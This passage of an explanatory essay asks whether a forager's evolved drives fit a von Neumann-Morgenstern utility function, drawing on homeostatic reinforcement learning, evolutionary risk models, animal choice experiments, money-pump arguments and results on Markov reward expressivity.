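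Buss also cites five studies, with 39,000 people in total, in which the young were more likely than the old to have ever had an episode of serious depression, even though the old had lived longer. He takes this as a sign that modern life is making depression more common, though he calls the idea speculative. But older people may have forgotten episodes from decades ago or not recognized them as depression. More recent evidence about eating alone fits his general picture. The *World Happiness Report* for 2025 found that how often people share meals predicts their well-being about as strongly as income or unemployment does, and that about one American in four had eaten every meal alone the day before. The link between shared meals and well-being may partly arise because unhappy people avoid company.

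If modern conditions were the main source of unhappiness, people in small traditional communities should be happy. In 2024, Eric Galbraith and his colleagues reported on 2,966 members of Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world, many of whom had very little money. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and four sites averaged more than 8, as the happiest rich countries do in other surveys. These results fit Buss's account, since these people generally live near their relatives, but they also fit Veenhoven's, since they suggest that quite different societies can meet human needs. People in different cultures may also understand the life satisfaction question differently.

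The Conversation's *Wired for happiness?* raises the common objection that such accounts can't be tested. Fossils can show what our ancestors ate and how they moved, but not what they felt. Buss himself says psychologists can offer only a few provisional answers about which mechanisms people have and what they evolved to do.

The complaint is strongest against claims about what ancestors felt and why. It is weaker against predictions about people alive today, because researchers can test these, as Balzarini's failure to replicate Kenrick's result shows. It also applies to both sides of the argument about reliability, because if nobody knows what a feeling evolved to do, nobody can use its history as evidence that it misleads people or guides them well. The forager would learn more about her envy by noticing what happens when she acts on it than by working out what it did for her ancestors.

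## How drives can be written as a utility function

Even if the forager's feelings mislead her about her well-being, she may choose as if she were maximising the expected value of a utility function. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences make this possible.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A walk with a 70% chance of figs and a 30% chance of nothing is a lottery, and so is a certain meal, which has only one possible outcome. The forager's preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

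- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes honey at least as much as figs, and figs at least as much as roots, she likes honey at least as much as roots.
- Continuity: if she prefers honey to figs and figs to roots, there is some chance of honey, with roots otherwise, that she likes exactly as much as figs for certain.
- Independence: if she prefers figs to roots, she also prefers a coin toss between figs and honey to a coin toss between roots and honey. The same holds for any other third prize and any other odds that leave her some chance of the figs or roots.

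LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* defines continuity as follows. If one gamble ranks between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is equally good. The axiom therefore rules out infinitely bad outcomes. If the forager prefers figs to roots and roots to death, she must be willing to give up safe roots for figs that carry some tiny risk of death.

We can use the axioms to build a utility function by giving honey, her favourite food, a utility of 1 and roots, her least favourite, a utility of 0. Suppose she is indifferent between figs for certain and a lottery with a ¾ chance of honey and a ¼ chance of roots. Figs then get a utility of ¾. If a coin toss decides whether she gets figs or roots, independence implies that she is just as happy when we replace the figs with that lottery. She then has a ½ × ¾ = ⅜ chance of honey and gets roots otherwise, and ⅜ is also the expected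 utility of the coin toss. We can reduce every lottery to a chance of honey in this way, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the higher chance.

Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) both give complete, computer-checked proofs of the theorem.

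The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives roots 1, figs 4 and honey 5, and these numbers represent the same preferences. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would work, but figs must stay three quarters of the way from roots to honey. If the numbers showed only her ranking, expected values would be meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin tosses. One is between options numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and the other is between options numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the ranking within each pair but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

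The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so the forager and her neighbour could have identical preferences even if honey delights one of them and the other just finds it less dull than any other food.

### What the function claims about her mind

The theorem applies even if the forager calculates nothing. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* points out that people can maximise expected utility without having the concept.

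How much the theorem assumes about her depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, completeness is doubtful, because she may have no view on whether a new friend is better than a dry winter. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, she satisfies completeness automatically, since she will do one thing or another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take the first view, while the second is popular among economists. The second also suits animals, which make choices whether or not they make judgements.

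A utility function explains little about the preferences it represents. In a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson, a professional gambler prefers one copy of a book to a coin toss between three copies and none. An economist concludes that he is averse to risk, because he has turned down a gamble that averages 1.5 books. The gambler replies that he loves risk but has no use for a second copy. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, explains why most expected utility theorists don't see this as a problem. For them, a utility function represents preferences without explaining them, so the same function can describe a man who dislikes gambling and a man who needs only one book.

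### Hunger and thirst as distances

The forager's drives look like poor material for a fixed function, because she wants figs in the morning and water in the afternoon. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show how one function can produce both desires. They describe the body by quantities such as blood sugar and temperature, each of which has a set point, the level that the body works to maintain. Drive, *D*, is the body's overall distance from its set points. In a simple version with two needs,

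*D* = (food deficit)² + (water deficit)²

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces *D*. If the forager is short of 3 units of food and 1 of water, her drive is 9 + 1 = 10. Eating one unit of food lowers it to 4 + 1 = 5, so eating earns a reward of 5.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points. Let *D*₀ be the drive now, *D*₁ the drive after one step, and so on, and let γ be the discount factor, which is below 1. The sum of discounted rewards is

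(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

*D*₁ appears twice, as −*D*₁ and as γ*D*₁, and together these make −(1 − γ)*D*₁. In the same way, the two terms in *D*₂ make −γ(1 − γ)*D*₂. Collecting all the terms gives

sum of discounted rewards = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) × (*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

This holds if she eventually reaches her set points, as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, or if her drive never exceeds some limit. She cannot change *D*₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the plan with the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of future drives.

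Suppose she starts with a drive of 10 and compares two plans. γ is 0.9, and she gets no hungrier or thirstier during either plan.

| Plan | Drive after each step | Discounted sum of drives | Discounted sum of rewards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Eat three times, then drink | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 7.61 | 9.24 |
| Drink, then eat three times | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 13.41 | 8.66 |

In each row, the last figure is 10 minus a tenth of the figure before it. The first plan is better because it relieves the worst deficit sooner. Without discounting, both plans would earn exactly 10, because the total reward would depend only on her starting and final states. A month of starvation would not reduce that total if she recovered afterwards.

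Keramati and Gutkin's conclusion that animals need to discount future rewards to stay healthy depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the forager instead received a penalty equal to her drive at every step, her penalties without discounting would total 8 under the first plan and 14 under the second, and she would still choose the first. The result therefore doesn't establish why real animals discount.

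There is a good case that drives can fit a utility function. The outcomes are sequences of bodily states, and the utility of a sequence is the negative of the discounted sum of its drives. If food is uncertain and a forager maximises her expected reward, she also maximises the expected value of this function, so her preferences between lotteries over bodily states satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

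### How her choice can reverse while the function stays the same

By afternoon, the forager has eaten well but walked in the heat, so she is short of 1 unit of food and 2 units of water.

| Deficits | Drive | Reward for eating one unit | Reward for drinking one unit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Food 3, water 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Food 1, water 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

She eats in the morning and drinks in the afternoon. An observer who wrote down only "figs" and "water" would find that she prefers figs to water and also water to figs, which no utility function allows. The contradiction disappears if the outcomes are the states of her body. She picks the state with the lower drive each time, 5 rather than 9 in the morning and 2 rather than 4 in the afternoon.

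The function also puts different needs on one scale. Spurrett pointed out that figs contain water as well as sugar. If a juicy fig supplies one unit of food and half a unit of water, eating it in the afternoon has a utility of 2.75, almost as much as the 3 from drinking. A small difference in effort could then decide which she chooses.

Several familiar facts about appetite follow from squaring the deficits. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. As a food deficit of 3 falls to zero, successive units give rewards of 5, 3 and 1. The forager is also cautious, because at a deficit of 3, one unit for certain gives a reward of 5, while a coin toss between two units and none gives an average of 4. Once she is full, another unit gives a reward of −1.

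The simple version leaves out how one need can suppress another. As Keramati and Gutkin remark, nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. Their general formula raises each deficit to the power *n*, adds the results and takes the *m*th root. It produces this suppression when *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, a forager short of 3 units of food gets a reward of 5 from eating one unit if she isn't thirsty, but only 2.9 if she is also short of 3 units of water.

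The model can also explain why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. An older theory by the psychologist Clark Hull, in which reward is the reduction of a drive, could not easily explain this, because the rats were moving away from a healthy temperature. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns the same response because warming up early reduces its total deviation from that temperature over the following day.

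### When taste misleads the body

The forager feels rewarded long before she has digested a fig, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that taste and smell provide an estimate of how the food will affect her body. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to sodium shortage, the need that made Robinson and Berridge's rats approach the lever.

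Seeking reward keeps the body stable only if these estimates are right on average. Saccharin tastes as if it will relieve hunger, but it doesn't. Very tasty food can cause a related problem even when it is nutritious. Suppose each unit of a rich food gives a reward bonus of 2 on top of the reward for reducing drive. When the forager is at her set point, another unit gives a reward of −1 + 2 = 1, so she eats it. The next would give −3 + 2 = −1, so she stops one unit above her set point. In general, a bonus of *T* on portions of size *K* has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*). A utility function still fits her eating, but it no longer describes what her body needs.

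Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that the body regulates. Novelty, company and having more figs than a neighbour have no known set point, so their theory does not cover them. We could still extend the utility function to cover envy by adding the neighbour's figs to the outcome, as we did with thirst.

### Any behaviour fits some function

A utility function can represent any choices if we can add any detail to the descriptions of the outcomes. Suppose a forager chooses the grove over the river, the river over the shade, and the shade over the grove. No function that assigns one number to each place fits these choices. But we could treat "the grove when the river was the alternative" and "the grove when the shade was the alternative" as different outcomes, and do the same for the river and the shade. A function that assigns 1 to each option she took and 0 to each option she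 turned down then fits all her choices.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes this point about agents in general. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises his argument that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others. By this standard, even a falling fig maximises utility, since we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it falls and 0 to the rest. Whole histories never repeat, so an observer can't see an agent rank the same two histories in opposite ways.

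Shah was responding to arguments that very capable AI systems must pursue goals because their choices will be coherent. Grace (2021) argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but the force she describes is weaker than a logical guarantee. The mathematical point about histories holds whichever of them is right.

It would also be a mistake to add nothing to the outcomes, since the forager isn't being inconsistent when thirst changes her choices. The philosopher John Broome argues that if the context changes how a person sees an option, the description of the option should include that change. This is sensible, but it gives us no way to distinguish a real change in what she is choosing from one we add only to protect the theory. We can't use the theorem to decide either, because it takes the list of outcomes as given.

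### What would give the claim content

A utility function is informative about the forager if it is simple enough to predict choices that weren't used to construct it. Suppose her food and water deficits can each be any whole number from 1 to 10. That makes 100 bodily states, and in each she either eats or drinks. A function that only records her behaviour needs 100 entries, and after 99 observations it still can't predict her choice in the last state. In the squared version of Keramati and Gutkin's model, relieving one unit of a deficit *d* gives a reward of *d*² − (*d* − 1)² = 2*d* − 1, which increases with *d*, so she always relieves the larger deficit. The model predicts her choice in the 90 states where the deficits differ.

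The model could easily be wrong. With deficits of 4 for food and 5 for water, she should drink. If she eats instead, we might keep the model by giving thirst a lower weight. The reward for drinking would then be 9 times the weight, which must be less than the 7 she gets for eating, so the weight must be below 7/9. But with that weight, she should also eat when both deficits are 4. If she drinks then, the lower weight doesn't work either, and we would need another adjustment. If we have to adjust the function after every surprise, it is turning into a record of what she did.

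Another safeguard is to measure the function's inputs without looking at choices. Keramati and Gutkin object that psychologists often explain behaviour by reward and then define reward as whatever animals seek. Physiologists can measure blood sugar and temperature directly. If those measurements predict what an animal will choose, the function does more than represent its preferences, and Hansson's gambler would have a way to prove his point.

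They also propose a test to distinguish their model from older ones. An animal presses a lever for 1 gram of food at a time, and after an hour each press brings only an eighth of a gram. If an animal eats whenever it falls below its set point, it should switch straight to a higher, steady rate of pressing. In their model, the animal first waits for the usual interval because it still expects a full gram. It then gets too little, presses many times in a burst, and settles at a rate below the burst but above the original one.

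Failing this test would count against their model, but not against the claim that some utility function fits the animal. Loosening the model would also make it harder to refute. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that obesity and drug tolerance might occur because experience moves the body's set points. This is plausible, but a set point that can move to wherever the body ends up predicts very little. They also acknowledge that a body can look as if it defends a set point when opposing processes have merely reached a balance. The same equations can describe both cases, so a good fit wouldn't show that the brain stores a target.

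### Fitness as a utility function

Physiological stability is only a means to reproduction, and parents sometimes sacrifice it for their young, so the function that organises the drives may be fitness. A rational agent maximises utility, and natural selection, loosely speaking, maximises fitness. Several authors have inferred from this parallel that selection should produce animals that maximise expected utility, and Robson's argument about unfamiliar choices supports the same conclusion. Okasha examines the parallel and thinks the inference holds for only some risks.

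Suppose one way of foraging always leads to 5 children, while another leads to 9 or 1 with equal probability. If the risky method's outcome is decided separately for each forager, for example by whether she meets a predator, a large group using it averages about 5 children each, and selection favours neither method. The expected number of children then works as a utility function.

If the outcome depends on the weather, the risk-takers all have 9 children in a good generation and 1 in a bad one. Over five good and five bad generations, their numbers multiply by 9⁵ = 59,049. The cautious foragers have 5 children each in every generation, so their numbers multiply by 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, and they take over. For shared risks like this one, selection favours whoever has the highest expected logarithm of the number of children.

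Each kind of risk can be matched by a utility function of the forager's own number of children, but no single function matches both. Any such function gives the two gambles the same expected utility, ½*u*(9) + ½*u*(1). Selection favors the gamble on individual luck exactly as much as 5 children for certain, but favors the gamble on the weather less, so that expected utility would have to be both equal to *u*(5) and less than *u*(5).

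According to a result by the biologist John McNamara, which Okasha uses, selection maximises a weighted average of offspring when the two kinds of risk are mixed. The weight on each state of the environment is proportional to its probability divided by the population's average number of offspring in that state. If nearly everyone gambles on the weather, the population averages 9 offspring in good years and 1 in bad ones, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The gamblers then score 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and a cautious forager scores 5. Some economic theories that drop the independence axiom also replace probabilities with other weights, and Okasha concludes that evolution has more in common with those theories than with expected utility.

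His conclusion, however, depends on what counts as an outcome. Dividing the forager's number of children by the population average, while leaving the probabilities alone, produces the same ranking. The cautious forager then scores ½ × 5/9 + ½ × 5/1, or about 2.8, and the gamblers score 1. This is an ordinary expected utility, provided that the outcome includes how many children everyone else has. Selection depends on relative success, which is a good reason to include that number. This leads to the prediction that a forager with such a function should be warier of a gamble that fails when her neighbours' gambles fail than of an equally risky one that depends on her luck alone.

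## Where a single utility function fails to fit

### Shared and independent luck

Suppose the forager's band can gather food in two ways. Those who stay near camp have 2 children each. Those who go further away have either 1 child or an average of 3.6, with equal probability. If each distant gatherer's outcome is independent, a large group of them averages 2.3 children each. Over ten generations, their numbers multiply by about 4,143, while the numbers of those near camp multiply by 1,024. If the weather instead gives all the distant gatherers the same outcome in each generation, five good and five bad generations multiply their numbers by about 605. Selection therefore favours distant gathering when outcomes are independent and staying near camp when they are shared. No utility function that depends only on a forager's own number of children can produce both choices.

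Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that selection can favour a gamble that looks plainly worse to the individual. In one of his examples, repeated by Okasha, the first gamble gives everybody 9 offspring or everybody 1, with equal probability. In the second, each individual has a separate, equal chance of 8.5 or 1. A selfish individual should choose the first gamble, since the odds and the bad outcome are the same and the good outcome is better. But over ten typical generations, the second multiplies a population by about 5.8 million, roughly a hundred times as much as the first.

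Expected utility would fit the forager's choices again if utility depended on its number of offspring relative to everyone else's. Okasha doubts that selection could produce that preference, because an animal would have to keep track of how many offspring the rest of the population had. If selection could produce only animals that care about their own offspring, or about things that lead to offspring, such as food, he expects their choices to violate expected utility.

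When animals share the same risk, natural selection can also favour randomising. Robson (2001) discusses an example by William Cooper and Robert Kaplan in which animals with white coats survive only snowy winters, and animals with dark coats survive only clear ones. If a quarter of winters are snowy and every animal stays dark, the first snowy winter kills them all. A lineage grows fastest when each animal turns white with a probability of ¼. This is hard to reconcile with maximising expected utility, because randomising between two options can never have a higher expected utility than the better one.

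Counting relative numbers removes the conflict here too. A white animal survives in only one winter in four, but only a quarter of the population survives that winter, so its share quadruples. A dark animal survives in three winters in four, along with three quarters of the population, so its share grows by a third. Since ¼ × 4 and ¾ × 4/3 both equal 1, an animal that maximised its expected share would be indifferent between the two coats. The coin toss would be consistent with its utility function, but the function would not explain why the odds are one in four.

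The case against shared risk depends partly on treating generations as separate steps. Robson and Robalino describe an objection by the economists Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes, who assumed that births happen continuously and that newborns can reproduce at once. A population that grows at a continuous rate of 4% a year half the time, and not at all the rest of the time, then grows exactly as fast as one with a constant rate of 2%, so sharing good and bad years doesn't slow growth. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes such gradual variation from disasters that suddenly cut a population, and finds that an ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can handle the gradual kind. But humans have to grow up before they have children. Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson showed that once fertility depends on age, shared and independent risk generally differ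 again.

Ryan Oprea and Robalino tested for the difference in the laboratory. Each participant chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and earned money for every box unless a laser fired at a random height hit the stack. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25, but people playing alone averaged 19.5. They took less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people facing the same laser. They might only have disliked gambling with other people's money, so in another version the 30 others had already chosen their own stacks. People still took less risk when the same laser threatened everyone. The extra caution disappeared when the experimenters hung a participant's stack from the ceiling, so that the participant tended to win when the others lost.

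The experiment supports the prediction that people dislike sharing bad luck with others, but the effect was modest, about the size of the usual difference in caution between men and women. Also, 30 people in a laboratory have no influence on anyone's relative number of offspring. Robson and Robalino suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that evolved for larger groups. A learned dislike of collective failure could produce the same result.

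### When the best choices form a cycle

A forager who gathers as much food as she can may still have preferences that form a cycle, even though such a cycle looks like a mistake. Suppose she has three hours, finds two foods at a time, and other animals take whatever she leaves for too long.

| Food | Amount | Time to gather | How long it lasts if she leaves it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honey | 6 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
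| Figs | 5 | 2 hours | No time |
| Berries | 3 | 1 hour | No time |

If she finds honey and figs, she can get only one of them, so she takes the honey. If she finds figs and berries, she can again get only one, so she takes the figs. But if she finds berries and honey, she picks the berries first, because the honey will still be there an hour later and she can bring home both, for a total of 9. An observer who recorded only what she went to first would conclude that she prefers honey to figs, figs to berries and berries to honey.

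The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a model with similar logic by the biologists John McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Alasdair Houston. An animal that does best by choosing an orange over a banana, and a banana over an apple, may not do best by choosing an orange over an apple, because the fruits take different amounts of time to eat. Adding a third option can also reverse a choice between two others. A developer who renovates one house at a time might prefer house B to house A, but buy A when house C is also for sale, because the renovation times fit together better.

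Houston, McNamara and Steer obtained cycles in an earlier model (*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, 2007) because an option that an animal doesn't choose today may still protect it later. For example, if the forager lives near a river that always has fish but also has crocodiles, she can risk trying a grove where the figs are unreliable, because she can still go to the river after several bad days. Without the river, she might do better to choose a poorer but steadier grove.

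These cycles disappear if the outcomes include what happens after each choice. The forager with the berries and honey prefers more food to less, and ranks total hauls of 9, 6, 5 and 3 in that order. The models therefore show that single choices can be a misleading guide to an animal's preferences, but not that an animal that behaves optimally lacks a utility function over its whole future.

### Experiments on animals

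Real animals also make choices that look inconsistent. In 1994, the biologist Sharoni Shafir found intransitive choices in some honeybees visiting artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. In 2001, Thomas Waite reported a similar result for grey jays reaching into tubes for raisins. The jays preferred one raisin 28 centimetres inside a tube to two raisins at 42 centimetres, and two at 42 to three at 56, but they didn't prefer the one raisin to the three. The birds may have compared the options with each other instead of giving each its own value.

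Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that some results of this kind come from how the animals are trained. Experimenters can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them. Some options give it more food than others, so it may be hungrier in one part of an experiment than in another.

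They tested this with starlings and a decoy, an inferior option that should not affect the choice between two better ones. One of the better options gave more food after a longer wait and the other gave less food after a shorter wait, so both gave half a unit of food per second of waiting. The two possible decoys each gave a quarter of a unit per second, but one brought in more food over a whole session, so birds trained with it were less hungry.

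Without any decoy, starlings that had received less food more strongly preferred the larger meal. Six other birds showed the same tendency when the researchers switched decoys, although the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.06). The researchers gave another six birds extra food to cancel the difference in intake, and switching decoys then had no detectable effect. A small effect could easily be missed in groups of six. But in the birds without extra food, and only in those birds, the preference for the larger meal also grew faster during sessions with the poorer decoy, as it should if hunger was building up.

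An animal's choice can depend on its past hunger as well as its present hunger. Kacelnik and his colleagues also trained starlings to use one food source when they were hungry and another when they had recently eaten. When the birds were later offered both, they tended to choose the one they had used when hungry, whether or not they were hungry at the time. In some tests they chose it even though it made them wait longer for the same food.

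Keramati and Gutkin's model suggests why a single utility function can fail to fit an animal's choices. In the model, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. A forager who learns about a distant grove in a famine and a nearby one in a good season may therefore remember the distant grove as much better. She will then walk further for identical figs, although a utility function based on her present bodily state would rank the nearby grove higher. Counting her memories as part of the outcome would restore the fit, but the function would then only record her preference, which is explained by how she learned about the groves.

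In the tiny worm *C. elegans*, a cycle of preferences can come from the senses themselves. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred odour A to B, B to C, and C to A. A group can produce such a cycle even if each member is consistent. If three worms rank the odours ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The researchers ruled out this explanation and traced the cycle to the way odours interact within single nerve cells. Because worms approach odours without training, differences in earlier meals are unlikely to explain the cycle.

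Other animals do rank their options consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies ranked females from genetically different lines in a single order, and that following it gave them more offspring. The flies mostly kept the ranking when they couldn't see or smell normally.

Even choices that follow a consistent ranking may not fit expected utility. Robson mentions experiments in which rats made transitive choices between gambles but showed a version of the Allais paradox. Suppose a forager prefers 3 figs for certain to an 80% chance of 4, but prefers a 20% chance of 4 to a 25% chance of 3. If getting no figs has a utility of 0, her first choice implies that *u*(3) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(4). Her second implies that 0.25 × *u*(3) is less than 0.2 × *u*(4), and multiplying by 4 gives *u*(3) less than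 0.8 × *u*(4), which contradicts the first. Her hunger is the same throughout, so a change in bodily state can't explain the conflict. She may find 20% and 25% hard to tell apart, in which case she is misjudging the odds and her tastes could be consistent.

*Irrational choice and the value of information* defends models of optimal choice against such findings, arguing that each departure from the models helps researchers improve them. This worked for the starlings because Schuck-Paim and colleagues changed the birds' food directly and predicted what would happen.

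### How consistent people are

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi et al., 2014) tested the consistency of choices made by 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, knowing that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one decision to the next, which made it possible to detect contradictions among a person's choices.

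Suppose a woman spends a budget of 100 on combination A when she could have had combination B for 88. In another round she spends her budget on B, although A would have left her with even more to spare. The first choice implies that she prefers A to B, and the second implies the opposite. The contradiction would disappear if her first budget had been just under 88, because she couldn't then have afforded B. Her consistency score is therefore about 0.88, where 1 means perfect consistency. The average score in the study was 0.881.

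People chose much more consistently than they would have at random, but most people's choices did not fit a utility function exactly. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher for consistency. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as income and education. Consistency may help people manage money, but whatever makes them careful in an experiment could also make them careful savers.

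The score measures how closely some utility function fits a person's choices between pairs of payments. It doesn't test the independence axiom. Simple habits can also produce high scores, since someone who put everything into the left-hand account every time would score 1.

### A committee of drives

Having inconsistent preferences is different from having no preference. Suppose each of three plans gets one score for the forager's hunger and another for fear, with a higher score meaning a better result for that drive.

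| Plan | Hunger | Fear |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go to the grove | 5 | 1 |
| Go to the grove and find honey there too | 6 | 1 |
| Stay in camp | 1 | 5 |

If she prefers one plan to another exactly when it is better for one drive and no worse for the other, she prefers the grove with honey to the grove without it. But she has no preference between either grove and staying in camp. Her preferences are incomplete. She isn't indifferent, because if the plain grove were as good as camp, the grove with honey would be better than camp. A single utility function cannot represent these preferences because it has to give the plain grove a number above, below or equal to camp's.

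John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a committee is often a better model of such an agent than a single utility function. Each member has its own utility function, and the agent changes its situation only if no member objects. In this model, a forager stays wherever she starts, whether in camp or at the grove, even though the utility functions for her hunger and fear are the same in both cases.

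This could explain why people sometimes stick with a job or a home they wouldn't choose from scratch. But a real forager whose hunger and fear conflict usually does act, and she may follow the stronger drive. If the balance between them depends on how hungry she is and how close the leopard sounds, a utility function that includes those facts could describe her choices. Wentworth's model fits best where people keep what they have despite a wide range of offers.

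### Money pumps

The usual argument for transitive preferences is that a trader could exploit someone whose preferences are not transitive. If the forager prefers honey to figs, figs to berries and berries to honey, she will pay a little to exchange berries for figs, a little more to exchange the figs for honey, and more again to exchange the honey for berries. She ends up with the berries she started with, minus the payments. This is called a money pump, and it works only if she wants to hold one food instead of another, so it wouldn't work on the forager who picks berries before honey to get both.

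Incomplete preferences seem to allow a weaker version. Suppose she plans to go to the grove with honey, and someone offers to let her stay in camp instead. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. She may then accept a second swap, from camp to the grove without honey, for the same reason. This leaves her with a plan she ranks below her original one. Defenders of completeness conclude that she should rank camp against both versions of the grove.

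Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, rejects this conclusion in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He points out that she can avoid the loss without completing her preferences by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the grove with honey, she can stay in camp but can't accept the plain grove. Wentworth's committee also avoids the trap, since fear would object to leaving camp. Thornley also argues that the theorem behind expected utility links a utility function to a set of axioms, but doesn't prove that everyone who violates an axiom will make choices that are worse by her own standards.

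Critics replied that his rule makes her behave as if she had filled in part of the ranking. After the first swap, she acts as if camp were better than the plain grove. The critics are right about the options in that sequence, but she could begin another day at the plain grove and stay there. If she had a fixed ranking with camp on top, she would go back to camp on both days.

Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argued that a committee could gain by making agreements in advance. Suppose the forager is resting in the shade, and tomorrow she will get one of two equally likely opportunities. One would be 5 better for hunger and 1 worse for fear, and the other would be the reverse. If each drive can block a change, she will turn down either one. But a policy of accepting whichever comes gives each drive an expected gain of ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2, so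 both gain by agreeing to it in advance. An agent that makes every such agreement acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of its drives, which is a single utility function.

That argument works for an agent that can compare whole policies and stick to one. Hunger and fear can't coordinate in this way, but selection could have a similar effect over many generations by favouring foragers whose drives were usefully balanced. It could do so only for choices that came up often enough to matter. Traders who offered the exact sequence of swaps needed to exploit someone were probably rare in ancestral environments, so the money pump gives little reason to expect evolved preferences to be complete everywhere.

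### Goals that a single reward can't express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), the AI researcher David Abel and his colleagues showed that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, cannot express some goals. For these rewards, their result disproves the common assumption among reinforcement learning researchers that a single reward can express any goal.

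Suppose the forager goes out every morning and returns every evening, and she can use the river path or the ridge path each time. To avoid an ambush, she should come back a different way. Two routines are acceptable: river then ridge, and ridge then river. Let *m* be the reward for a path in the morning and *e* the reward for it in the evening, after discounting. The rewards for the two acceptable routines add up to

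*m*(river) + *e*(ridge) + *m*(ridge) + *e*(river)

The rewards for the two unacceptable routines, river both ways and ridge both ways, are made up of the same four terms as the rewards for the two acceptable ones. If both acceptable routines earn 10, the unacceptable ones must also average 10, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. Therefore, no choice of rewards can make only the acceptable routines best.

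If the forager remembers which path she took in the morning, the problem goes away. "Evening after the river path" and "evening after the ridge path" are then different situations, and in each the reward can favour the path she hasn't taken. The result shows that a single reward can fall short when an agent's description of its situation leaves something out, but not that a creature with a memory needs several rewards.

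Michael Bowling and his colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth requires that putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor, whatever the futures are. If honey is worth 10 more than roots and the factor is 0.9, the difference is 9 when both come one step later.

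Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate these axioms. The "dogmas" come from Abel and colleagues (2024), who criticised reinforcement learning for focusing on the environment at the expense of the agent, treating learning as a search that ends once a solution is found, and reducing every goal to a reward. Hamidi and Deacon think that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that succeed in different ways and can't be ranked on a common scale. This may be true of evolution as a whole, but it doesn't show that one grasshopper, or one forager, lacks preferences between the options she faces.

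Their argument about independence applies more directly to individual choice. They accept that one function can combine several drives, as Keramati and Gutkin's does, and that an animal's state can include its changing priorities. But they think many drives keep a quantity within limits rather than maximize it, because an animal dies if its body gets too hot or too dry. Suppose the forager wants as many figs as she can get while keeping her average risk of death per trip at or below 1%.

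| Plan | Figs | Risk of death |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grove | 10 | 2% |
| River | 3 | 1% |
| Camp | 0 | 0% |

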